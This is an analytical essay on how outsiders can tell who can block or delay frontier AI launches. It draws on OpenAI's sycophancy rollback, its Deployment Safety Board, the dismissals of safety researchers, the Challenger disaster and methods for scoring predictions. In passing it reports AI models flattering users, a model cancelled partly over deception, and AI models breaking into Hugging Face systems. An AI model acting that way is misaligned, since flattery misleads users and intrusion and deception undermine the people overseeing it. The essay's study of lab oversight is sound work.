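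Whichever side is right, the dispute shows that the people who interpret OpenAI's framework can affect a launch as much as those who amend it, though they attract less attention. The launch went ahead on a particular reading of the rule, and the Safety Advisory Group supplied part of the judgement that made the safeguards unnecessary. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish and justify a "material modification" of its framework, but DLA Piper notes that the law doesn't define the term. A company could argue that a clarification in a model card doesn't qualify.

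The accusation in September was simpler. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to comply with SB 53, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

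OpenAI may have assigned the tiers but left them out of the cards, which would raise a question about its duty to publish results. Or it may never have assigned them, which would raise a question about its duty to follow its own framework. Either way, three launches in four months went ahead without published tiers, which is fairly strong evidence that nobody with the power to stop a launch treated publishing them as a condition of launching. It doesn't show that anyone objected. The staff who wrote the Frontier Governance Framework may have had little contact with those who prepared the launches, in which case a missing tier could be a clerical error rather than a sign that safety staff were overruled.

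California could find out more than outsiders can, but it hasn't said whether it will. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Another gap in SB 53 was that it didn't apply to the break-in by OpenAI's models that summer, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, was by then asking the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

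## How do outside readings compare with internal records?

Outsiders can occasionally check their guesses about who made a decision. A company may publicly review its own mistake, a lawsuit may put its executives under oath, or dismissed employees may publish their account of a dispute. None of these records is complete, and the people who produce them usually have something to gain. A nearly complete record has to come from outside AI. The presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger had access to almost everything, and it found something that nobody could have guessed from watching the launch.

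### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, with replies that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

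An outsider could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI can reverse a launch within days, and that nobody at the company had noticed the problem beforehand. A fault that shows up over one weekend doesn't look like something a tester had seen and let through. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short and listed remedies. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) much preferred the fuller review that OpenAI published on 2 May, and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

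According to that review, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had four kinds of evidence before the launch.

| Check | Result | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | Favoured launching |
| Expert testers, who spend time talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI considered waiting, then launched |
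| Safety evaluations | No problem mentioned | Could block a launch, mostly over harm by malicious users |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Users seemed to like it | The reason OpenAI gave for launching |

None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The testers didn't explicitly flag it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI went with the favorable measurements over a few people's unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

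The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The company's A/B tests use the same kind of rating. People who enjoy flattery may approve of a sycophantic model as readily as a better one, in which case their approval does little to distinguish the two (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The testers' unease was vague, but no other evidence suggested the fault.

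OpenAI could reverse the launch quickly, as guessed, but it was wrong to guess that nobody had noticed anything odd. Still, the review doesn't show that leadership overruled the testers. It doesn't mention anyone asking for a delay, and someone who finds a model slightly odd may still be content to release it. The review explains the evidence in detail but attributes the decision to "we" throughout, so it's unclear who made it.

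The admission is fairly credible because it makes OpenAI look worse than the guess it replaced. Going ahead despite a warning is less forgivable than missing a fault. However, OpenAI wrote the review after it knew how the launch had turned out, which may have made a passing remark look like a considered warning.

The review is most useful for showing the grounds on which OpenAI could stop a launch. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. Safety staff might therefore have been able to veto a model that helped with weapons but not one that flattered people.

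OpenAI promised to change this by explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch. It said problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was only indirect or subjective and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before deployment, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an early version. If OpenAI kept its word, launches before and after May 2025 need different maps of who decides. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over deception, is consistent with the new rule.

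Accounts of who decides at AI labs can miss how most changes reach users if they are based on big launches. One example is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, one of five major updates OpenAI had made to the model there since May 2024. OpenAI didn't announce it in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, yet ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The company described its safety testing in system cards only for big new launches, so outsiders had little chance to examine this update.

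### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main backer, once shared a Deployment Safety Board to review risky releases. An outsider in 2023 who knew about the board would probably have assumed that no risky model reached the public without its approval. OpenAI's behaviour seemed to fit this assumption, since it said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it that March.

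Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before its release without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. In 2024, Microsoft first told the New York Times that the tests hadn't used GPT-4, then acknowledged that some had and that the safety board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

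OpenAI's board may well have been able to refuse a release that someone brought to it, but Microsoft had the model and could release it to users without asking. The directors had formal authority over OpenAI but learned of Microsoft's test in India by luck. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes that deployment as one of the red flags that led them to briefly fire Altman in November 2023.

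The second episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the firing. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its charitable purpose, which went to trial in Oakland in 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. She said this was untrue. Hagey had earlier reported that when Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, he said he had never told Altman that.

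The claims about the two episodes differ a good deal in how well the record supports them.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval | Hagey | Microsoft acknowledged it after first denying that the tests used GPT-4 |
| Altman told Murati that lawyers had exempted a new model from review | Murati, under oath | One participant's account of a conversation |
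| What Altman said about the lawyers was false | Murati and the former director Tasha McCauley, under oath | Contested testimony, and the two may not be independent |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer | An allegation |

Murati's testimony doesn't establish Molo's claim. If she discovered before the launch that the lawyers hadn't exempted the model, she could still have sent the model to the board. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Molo also put the claim to an expert witness, David Schizer, who said a company's board could not accept such conduct. But Schizer's job was to give an opinion on facts that Molo supplied, so his answer isn't evidence either way of whether they were true.

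The agreement between Murati and McCauley may be weaker evidence than it seems. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. McCauley was one of the recipients. If she learned about GPT-4 Turbo from the memo or from Murati, her testimony shows that the board believed the story but adds little evidence that it was true.

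Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a reason to criticise Altman. But Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* notes that she backed his return in 2023 because she thought OpenAI might otherwise fall apart. That makes a long-standing grudge less plausible, though she could still have misremembered or misunderstood the conversation. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to hurt a competitor of Musk's company. That may be true, but it wouldn't make her account false.

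Even sworn evidence usually reaches outsiders through news reports, which can garble it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* applies the same words to Musk. Murati joined OpenAI after Musk had left its board, so the second version is probably a mistake, but a reader who saw only that version would blame Musk instead of Altman.

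The verdict also doesn't establish whether Altman misdescribed a safety review. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman, and that the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and its charitable mission, so the jury could have rejected them either way.

So the simple account, in which nothing risky is released without the board's approval, is wrong for India and neither confirmed nor refuted for GPT-4 Turbo. If Murati is right, the most important power in the GPT-4 Turbo case was being able to say that the review didn't apply. A board can be strict about every model it reviews and still lose control if an executive can keep a model from it by reporting a lawyer's opinion that nobody checks. OpenAI's 2025 framework closes this gap on paper by letting the Safety Advisory Group settle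 unclear cases, but that only helps if someone refers them to the group.

A dated message from the lawyer would show whether Altman had any basis for what he said, and the board's autumn 2023 agenda would show whether it reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before the launch.

### The dismissals of October 2026

By September 2026, outsiders had good reason to think that OpenAI's staff could pass safety problems to independent reviewers. The company had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators more access. These events implied a chain of control in which employees could inform METR, METR could inform the public, and the public's reaction might put pressure on OpenAI's leaders.

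On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

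OpenAI says the three researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a "thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies. According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI hasn't published the details.

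The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They say they acted within the norms of the time and don't believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. They deny leaking a story about Astra's monitorability to The Information, a technology news site. Balesni says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and discussed his work with board members and senior executives.

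Each of them gives a different account of the reason they heard, which makes it risky to treat the dismissals as one event:

- Korbak says the company told him, without details and only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
- Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property.
- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she reported it within minutes.

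By Wang's account, her case has nothing to do with METR. If OpenAI wanted to punish contact with outside reviewers, her dismissal needs another explanation, such as her work on slowing down frontier development. If OpenAI was cracking down on careless handling of information, that would explain all three cases, provided that Korbak and Balesni did share something they shouldn't have.

OpenAI's statements about METR are a little hard to reconcile. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the dismissals to its communication with METR. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which seems to mean that this work was part of the complaint, though not all of it. METR declined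 to comment on the dismissals.

The two sides may agree on more of the facts than their language suggests. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter says staff were developing them as the investigation went on and that Korbak tried to follow them "as they then stood". He may have sent METR something that he considered part of his job and his employer considered forbidden. Whether that was misconduct depends on what the rules were on the day he sent it, so the written policy and the date of the message would be more useful than further statements. It would also help to know how OpenAI had treated people who shared similar material for commercial reasons.

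The channel from staff to METR worked in August in the sense that METR got internal records and published its findings. But OpenAI had opened the channel itself, and had earlier described confidentiality and publication terms that govern its work with outside testers. Reviewers who depend on an invitation can learn a great deal when the company wants them to. Neither the August report nor the dismissals show whether the channel passes the harder test of letting an employee safely tell METR something that leadership would rather keep inside.

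The dismissals make it less likely that the lab protects staff who speak frankly to reviewers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab that punishes such staff dismisses the reviewers' main contact soon after a critical report 10% of the time, while a lab that protects them does so 2% of the time because of a real breach. The dismissal would then favour the first kind of lab by a factor of five, or about seven decibels. Strong evidence that Korbak broke a clear rule would bring that factor closer to 1.

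According to Korbak, the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard walked him out. Someone other than the head of safety may have made the decision. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

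One of those recommendations can be roughly checked against what OpenAI did next. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named METR as one of four organisations that would send assessors into the company.

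The second fear looks better founded. Altman had promised employee-level access, but many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad the pilot existed at all but agreed that it didn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI may have narrowed the access for reasons unrelated to the three researchers, such as security. Its protocols cover discussions with employees and how to settle disputes, so the next person in Korbak's job may at least have a written procedure to follow. Meanwhile, colleagues who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell what to avoid.

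### The Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA had postponed the launch three times and called off another attempt on the day it was scheduled. The late launch of another shuttle disrupted preparations and caused the first postponements. A forecast of bad weather then ruled out 26 January. On the 27th, technicians had trouble with a hatch handle, and by the time they fixed it, the crosswinds at the emergency runway were too strong.

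An outsider who had followed all this would probably have thought that almost anyone at NASA could stop a launch. The agency had called off a launch attempt because of a door handle and wind, while the press was mocking its delays. The outsider would probably also have expected NASA to wait if engineers had serious doubts about the rocket.

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the Challenger accident. It interviewed more than 160 people and examined about 6,300 documents. Its report of June 1986 shows that engineers objected to the launch, but that their objection got no higher than two levels below the people who made the final decision.

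The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal properly. The forecast for launch morning was below freezing. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol recommended in a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that the shuttle not launch below 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest previous flight.

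Marshall's managers objected strongly. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol then left the call for about half an hour. One of its executives told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement and rejoined the call in favour of launching.

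If Hardy meant what he said, Thiokol as a company had the power to block the launch, but only its managers could use that power, not its engineers. The Commission concluded that the managers gave way to accommodate NASA, a very important customer.

The objection went no further up NASA's launch chain. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, told the director of Marshall about it, but the director had no formal part in the launch decision. Neither man told Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, or Jesse Moore, the senior official responsible for the launch. Reinartz testified that he thought the concern had been resolved at his level. The Commission considered it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

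Marshall had also placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters in July 1985, after earlier damage to the seals. It meant that no shuttle should fly until someone had fixed the problem or justified an exception. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and Aldrich and Moore knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. An outsider who had seen only the constraint would have recorded a strong power to block launches, even though it never stopped one.

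Other concerns that week got much further than the one about the seals.

| Concern | What supported it | Who heard it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswinds at the emergency runway | A measurement above a fixed limit | The launch team and senior managers | NASA called off the attempt on 27 January |
| Ice on the launch pad | Inspections, and a contractor that wouldn't vouch for safety | Aldrich | More inspection, then launch |
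| Cold O-rings | Damage on earlier flights and engineers' judgement | Thiokol and Marshall managers | Launch |

The wind was above the limit, so the launch stopped without any argument. The Thiokol engineers had seen a worrying pattern in a few flights but couldn't prove that the seals would fail. Thiokol's head of engineering told the Commission that contractors normally had to prove a rocket was ready to fly, but this time they felt they had to prove it wasn't. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts during training reverses the burden those engineers faced. Its GPT-4o testers were in a position closer to the engineers', because they had misgivings but the measurements were good.

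In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed part of the Commission's account. She argued that Marshall's managers hadn't knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Over several years, they and the engineers had come to accept damage to the seals as normal, and the managers followed the usual procedures on the night before the launch. Even 6,300 documents left room for disagreement about motives, but much less about the path of the objection, which a map of authority has to show correctly.

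The earlier postponements gave almost no information about whether engineers could stop a launch over a doubt they couldn't prove, because weather and scheduling delays would have been just as common either way. They did show that NASA would wait when a reading crossed a written limit.

The same distinction matters at an AI lab. If a lab delays a launch because a model failed a test for weapons risk, that is some evidence that it would delay another launch after a similar failure. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a tester dislikes how the model behaves but has no number to support the objection. The claim "the safety team can delay a launch" is therefore too vague to put on a map unless it also specifies the grounds for delay and the proof the team would need.

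## Which decisions leave no public trace, and can the test correct for them?

Outsiders usually notice a delay only if the lab has announced a launch date or somebody has leaked one. Altman had told the public when to expect OpenAI's open-weight model, so its missed dates made the news. If he hadn't, OpenAI could have delayed the model just as long for the same safety tests without outsiders knowing.

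A decision not to release a model, or not to propose releasing it, is an unseen veto if it leaves no public trace. An objection is most likely to stay hidden if it comes early, before anyone has set a date, and a good safety process should produce early objections. The delays that outsiders see are therefore a biased sample, with too many late and messy ones. If unseen vetoes were a random selection of all vetoes, they would do little harm to the method, because outsiders would only have fewer cases to study.

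### What outsiders would count

Suppose a lab plans 100 releases over several years and its safety body blocks 10 of them, 8 before any date is public. Outsiders see two blocked releases and infer a rate of 2%, when the true rate is 10%. (If they don't know how many releases the lab planned, they can divide only by the 90 launches and the 2 visible blocks, which gives 2.2%.)

The correction is easy if an outsider knows what share of blocks becomes public. Here it is one in five, so 2 public blocks imply 10 in total. In practice the outsider has to guess the share, and a guess of one in two gives 4 blocked releases, while one in ten gives 20. Luck also matters with so few events. If each of the 10 blocks has an independent 20% chance of becoming public, outsiders will see none about 11% of the time, and four or more about 12% of the time.

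Suppose the lab has a stronger safety body, which refuses risky models so reliably that product teams stop proposing them. The teams retrain or drop the ten models that the body would have refused, and the body approves the other 90. It has never blocked a model, so its record looks the same as that of a body nobody listens to.

| Safety body | Risky releases proposed | Releases blocked | Blocks that outsiders see | Risky models released |
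|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks risky releases | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Deters risky proposals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has no power | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An outsider who counts only visible blocks would conclude that a safety body that deters dangerous proposals is as weak as one with no power. But different models would reach the public under each, so outsiders should examine the released models too. If independent testers keep finding dangerous models on sale, deterrence is a poor explanation for the absence of blocks. If they don't, the teams may be afraid of the safety body, or they may be careful anyway.

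### Anticipated reactions

In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions", by which people adjust what they ask for to what they expect others to accept. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like. Congress passes them all, but that doesn't show that the president has power over Congress.

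A safety body can build the same kind of record. Suppose its members have twelve serious worries in a year but raise only the four they expect the chief executive to accept, and leadership acts on all four. The body then has a perfect record, although it may have no power to block anything. A safety body can therefore look weaker than it is when product teams anticipate its objections, and stronger than it is when it anticipates the chief executive's.

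A dropped proposal isn't always evidence of power either. Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man obeys because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference. Similarly, a product team may drop a risky release because safety staff persuaded it to. Only if the team still wanted the release, and gave up because it expected a refusal, is the decision evidence that the body can block. Even then, the team may have been wrong to expect a refusal.

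Bachrach and Baratz call the use of sanctions "an admission of defeat", since the threat alone has failed. For example, President Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 because he couldn't get the general to comply. On this view, a visible block at a lab means that some team thought the launch was worth trying despite the threat of a block. But punishing one person may restore the threat for everyone else, so a strong safety body might block one launch publicly and then not need to block another for years. A body that lost its power after one success would leave the same record.

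The political scientist Robert Dahl later changed his definition of influence to allow for such cases. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* says the 1976 version focused on how one person's preferences change another's behaviour. By that standard, a safety body has influence over releases if teams would have proposed different models had the body wanted something else. Outsiders might see signs of this when the body's membership changes. If riskier models started to appear soon after a more lenient chair took over, the previous chair had probably been deterring teams from proposing them. However, OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair of its Safety Advisory Group, so a lenient appointment there might only reflect a change of mind among the leadership.

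### Questions that never reach a decision

Dahl had made his name with *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of power in New Haven, Connecticut. He looked at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged people influential if they got their proposals adopted. He found that different people were influential in each area and concluded that power in the city was dispersed.

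In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) pointed out that political scientists regularly found power dispersed in the towns they studied, while sociologists regularly found it held by a few people. According to Baldwin, they criticized Dahl for studying the power to start and veto proposals but ignoring the power to keep a proposal from being considered. Outsiders who study only contested launches use much the same method as Dahl and may also miss this second kind of power.

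Some of the most important questions at a lab may never come up as launch decisions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Outsiders learned of this from the company's latest Risk Report. Because no launch was planned, a log of missed dates would never have included Model 2. Even with the report, the plan not to release it could result from a veto, high running costs, or a better model being on the way.

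A lab can also hide decisions about a model it has released. Goldman (2026) reported that when Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available in June, it covertly limited customers' use of the model for AI research, then reversed the policy almost immediately.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the concept of "nondecisions" was not useful because it mixed up covert control with a community's general biases, and that studying decisions could serve the same purpose. He has a point, since taking a question off an agenda is itself a decision, made by a particular manager on a particular date, and an investigator with the emails could study it like any other. But outsiders rarely have the emails, and there won't be any if nobody at the lab thought to ask the question.

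### Which delays a lab announces

Anthropic's Mythos models show how late a delay can become public. According to Constantin, Amodei said in October that the company had had them since February. Anthropic published the first official document about the hold, the system card for Mythos Preview, on 7 April, about two months into it. General release followed in June. In a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed the hold as one of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer.

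Other delays became public in a similar way. Anthropic disclosed its summer training pauses only after OpenAI had announced its own. Axios reported that Anthropic had also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. Amodei said in November that launches had slipped, but they still have no public dates.

Outsiders heard about these decisions when the company had a reason to discuss them. A chief executive defending his record is likely to list the delays he is proud of choosing and leave out any that a subordinate forced on him. A public list of delays will then seem to support the chief-executive map even if the blocking map is true.

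### Recording predictions in advance

Outsiders can't recover unseen vetoes by keeping better notes. They can avoid adding a bias of their own, though, by remembering only the dramatic delays and working out afterwards which map "predicted" them. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Log every release by the chosen labs, and every target date as soon as it becomes public, with its source and how firm it sounded. Include the launches that arrive on time, because a rate of delay needs a denominator.
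2. Before the outcome, list everything that might happen and write down how probable each outcome is on each rival map. The probabilities for one map must add up to 1, so that it can't take credit for every result. Publish the list with a date.
3. Afterwards, record the stated reason, the person who announced it and the named decision-maker in separate columns. Leave the named decision-maker blank if the lab only says "we".
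4. Score the maps by the likelihood ratio for what happened, using the probabilities written down beforehand.
5. Report ties. If two maps gave the outcome nearly the same probability, say within one decibel, the entry stays in the log as a tie.

The third step should rely on the lab's own words where possible, because headlines can describe the wrong event. For example, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had pushed back training, but the article's headline was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

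Any total of blocked releases should also come with a range that allows for the hidden ones.

### Predictions for January 2027

Anthropic's January review of its pretraining delay is a good opportunity to try this. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress, so outsiders know the date and the condition but, as of early December, not the outcome.

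Under the blocking map, someone responsible for safety or security, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer, can keep a training run from starting even if Amodei wants it. Under the readiness map, the run starts when the computing power and the data are ready. The probabilities below are guesses that illustrate the method, with 31 January as the cut-off.

| Outcome by 31 January 2027 | Blocking map | Chief-executive map | Readiness map |
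|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces that training has begun, without naming who approved it | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Anthropic extends the delay for safety and attributes the decision to "we" | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| No announcement | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| The delay continues, with credible evidence that Amodei wanted to start | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Training begins over a recorded safety objection that still stands | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

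Each outcome in the first three rows is about as likely under the blocking map as under the chief-executive map, and together they have a probability of 93% under both. So the result in January will most likely do little to settle who can block whom. If the blocking map is true, an outsider should expect to gain only about 0.4 decibels of evidence for it over the chief-executive map. An outcome in either of the last two rows would change the odds between the two maps by a factor of six.

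An unexplained extension would be stronger evidence against the readiness map, which gives it a probability of 0.10, compared with 0.22 on the chief-executive map. But this assumes that a lab wouldn't want an extension it didn't need. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* notes that smaller research projects are continuing. The forecaster Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

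The announcement may even have helped Anthropic, whose shares rose that day. It also came soon after a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, as Nolan reported. A company that can please both investors and critics by waiting may well wait a little longer than it needs to. If the readiness map's probability for an extension is really 0.20, the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.1, which is another tie.

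Outside pressure could also produce an extension on any of the three maps. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the labs and the administration's AI task force have agreed, in a nonbinding accord, on an end-of-December deadline for hiring external safety auditors. Auditors who start work just before the review might find a security weakness that nobody inside had raised. The labs also go through a voluntary federal review, and Axios reported in August that the government hadn't published the details of that review. The log should have a column for outside parties, even if it usually stays empty.

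Silence would be especially hard to interpret because nobody outside can see a training run begin. No announcement might mean that Anthropic started on time, quietly extended the delay or hadn't finished the review. If a later Risk Report or system card gives the start date, the outsider should score the event again using the original probabilities.

Anthropic could make the review more informative by publishing, before January, the standard its security must meet and the name of the person who judges whether it does. Only Anthropic can check whether it is "satisfied." With a published standard, outsiders could at least see whether training began after the company had missed it.

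Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones may later provide a harder test. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, much more than the training delay does. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. If Amodei someday wants to drop it and can't, and outsiders hear about it, they will learn something about who can block him.

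### Disclosures that would help most

Records of dissent would be the most valuable disclosure, because the claims about who decides differ only on what happens when the safety body and the chief executive want different things. For each major decision, a lab could publish whether anyone with a formal role objected, when they did so, and whether they withdrew the objection before the launch. Labs could reasonably reply that staff would speak less freely and that colleagues in a small group would easily identify the objector. Some people might also object just to protect themselves if things go wrong. Publishing only the number of standing objections every six months would reduce the first two problems but make it harder to match an objection to a launch.

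Dated decision records would show what each person wanted before the outcome was known. A useful record would contain the original proposal, the target date, the recommendation, the decision and the name of whoever made it. A lab could object that publishing these records would reveal product plans to competitors and security weaknesses to attackers. Lawyers would worry about lawsuits and might tell staff to write less down, which would make the records less honest. Delaying publication by a year and redacting some details would protect most commercial secrets, but would not resolve the lawyers' concerns.

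Counts of blocked releases would be the easiest data to publish, but also the easiest to misread. A count of zero could come from a powerful body or a useless one, as in the example above, so the lab would also have to count the proposals that teams withdrew or changed after talking to safety staff. The lab could object that these conversations are informal and that nobody knows when an idea becomes a proposal. It could also inflate the numbers by proposing a few releases that had no chance of approval. Teams might stop asking safety staff for early advice if each request were counted.

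A lab could avoid some of these problems by showing the records to outside evaluators instead of publishing them. Anthropic has already given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", according to Johnson. Such evaluators could check a sample of withdrawn proposals and report how many times leadership had wanted to go ahead, without naming the models or the staff. But they would need permission to publish a result that embarrassed the company, and they would still miss proposals that teams abandoned before writing anything down.
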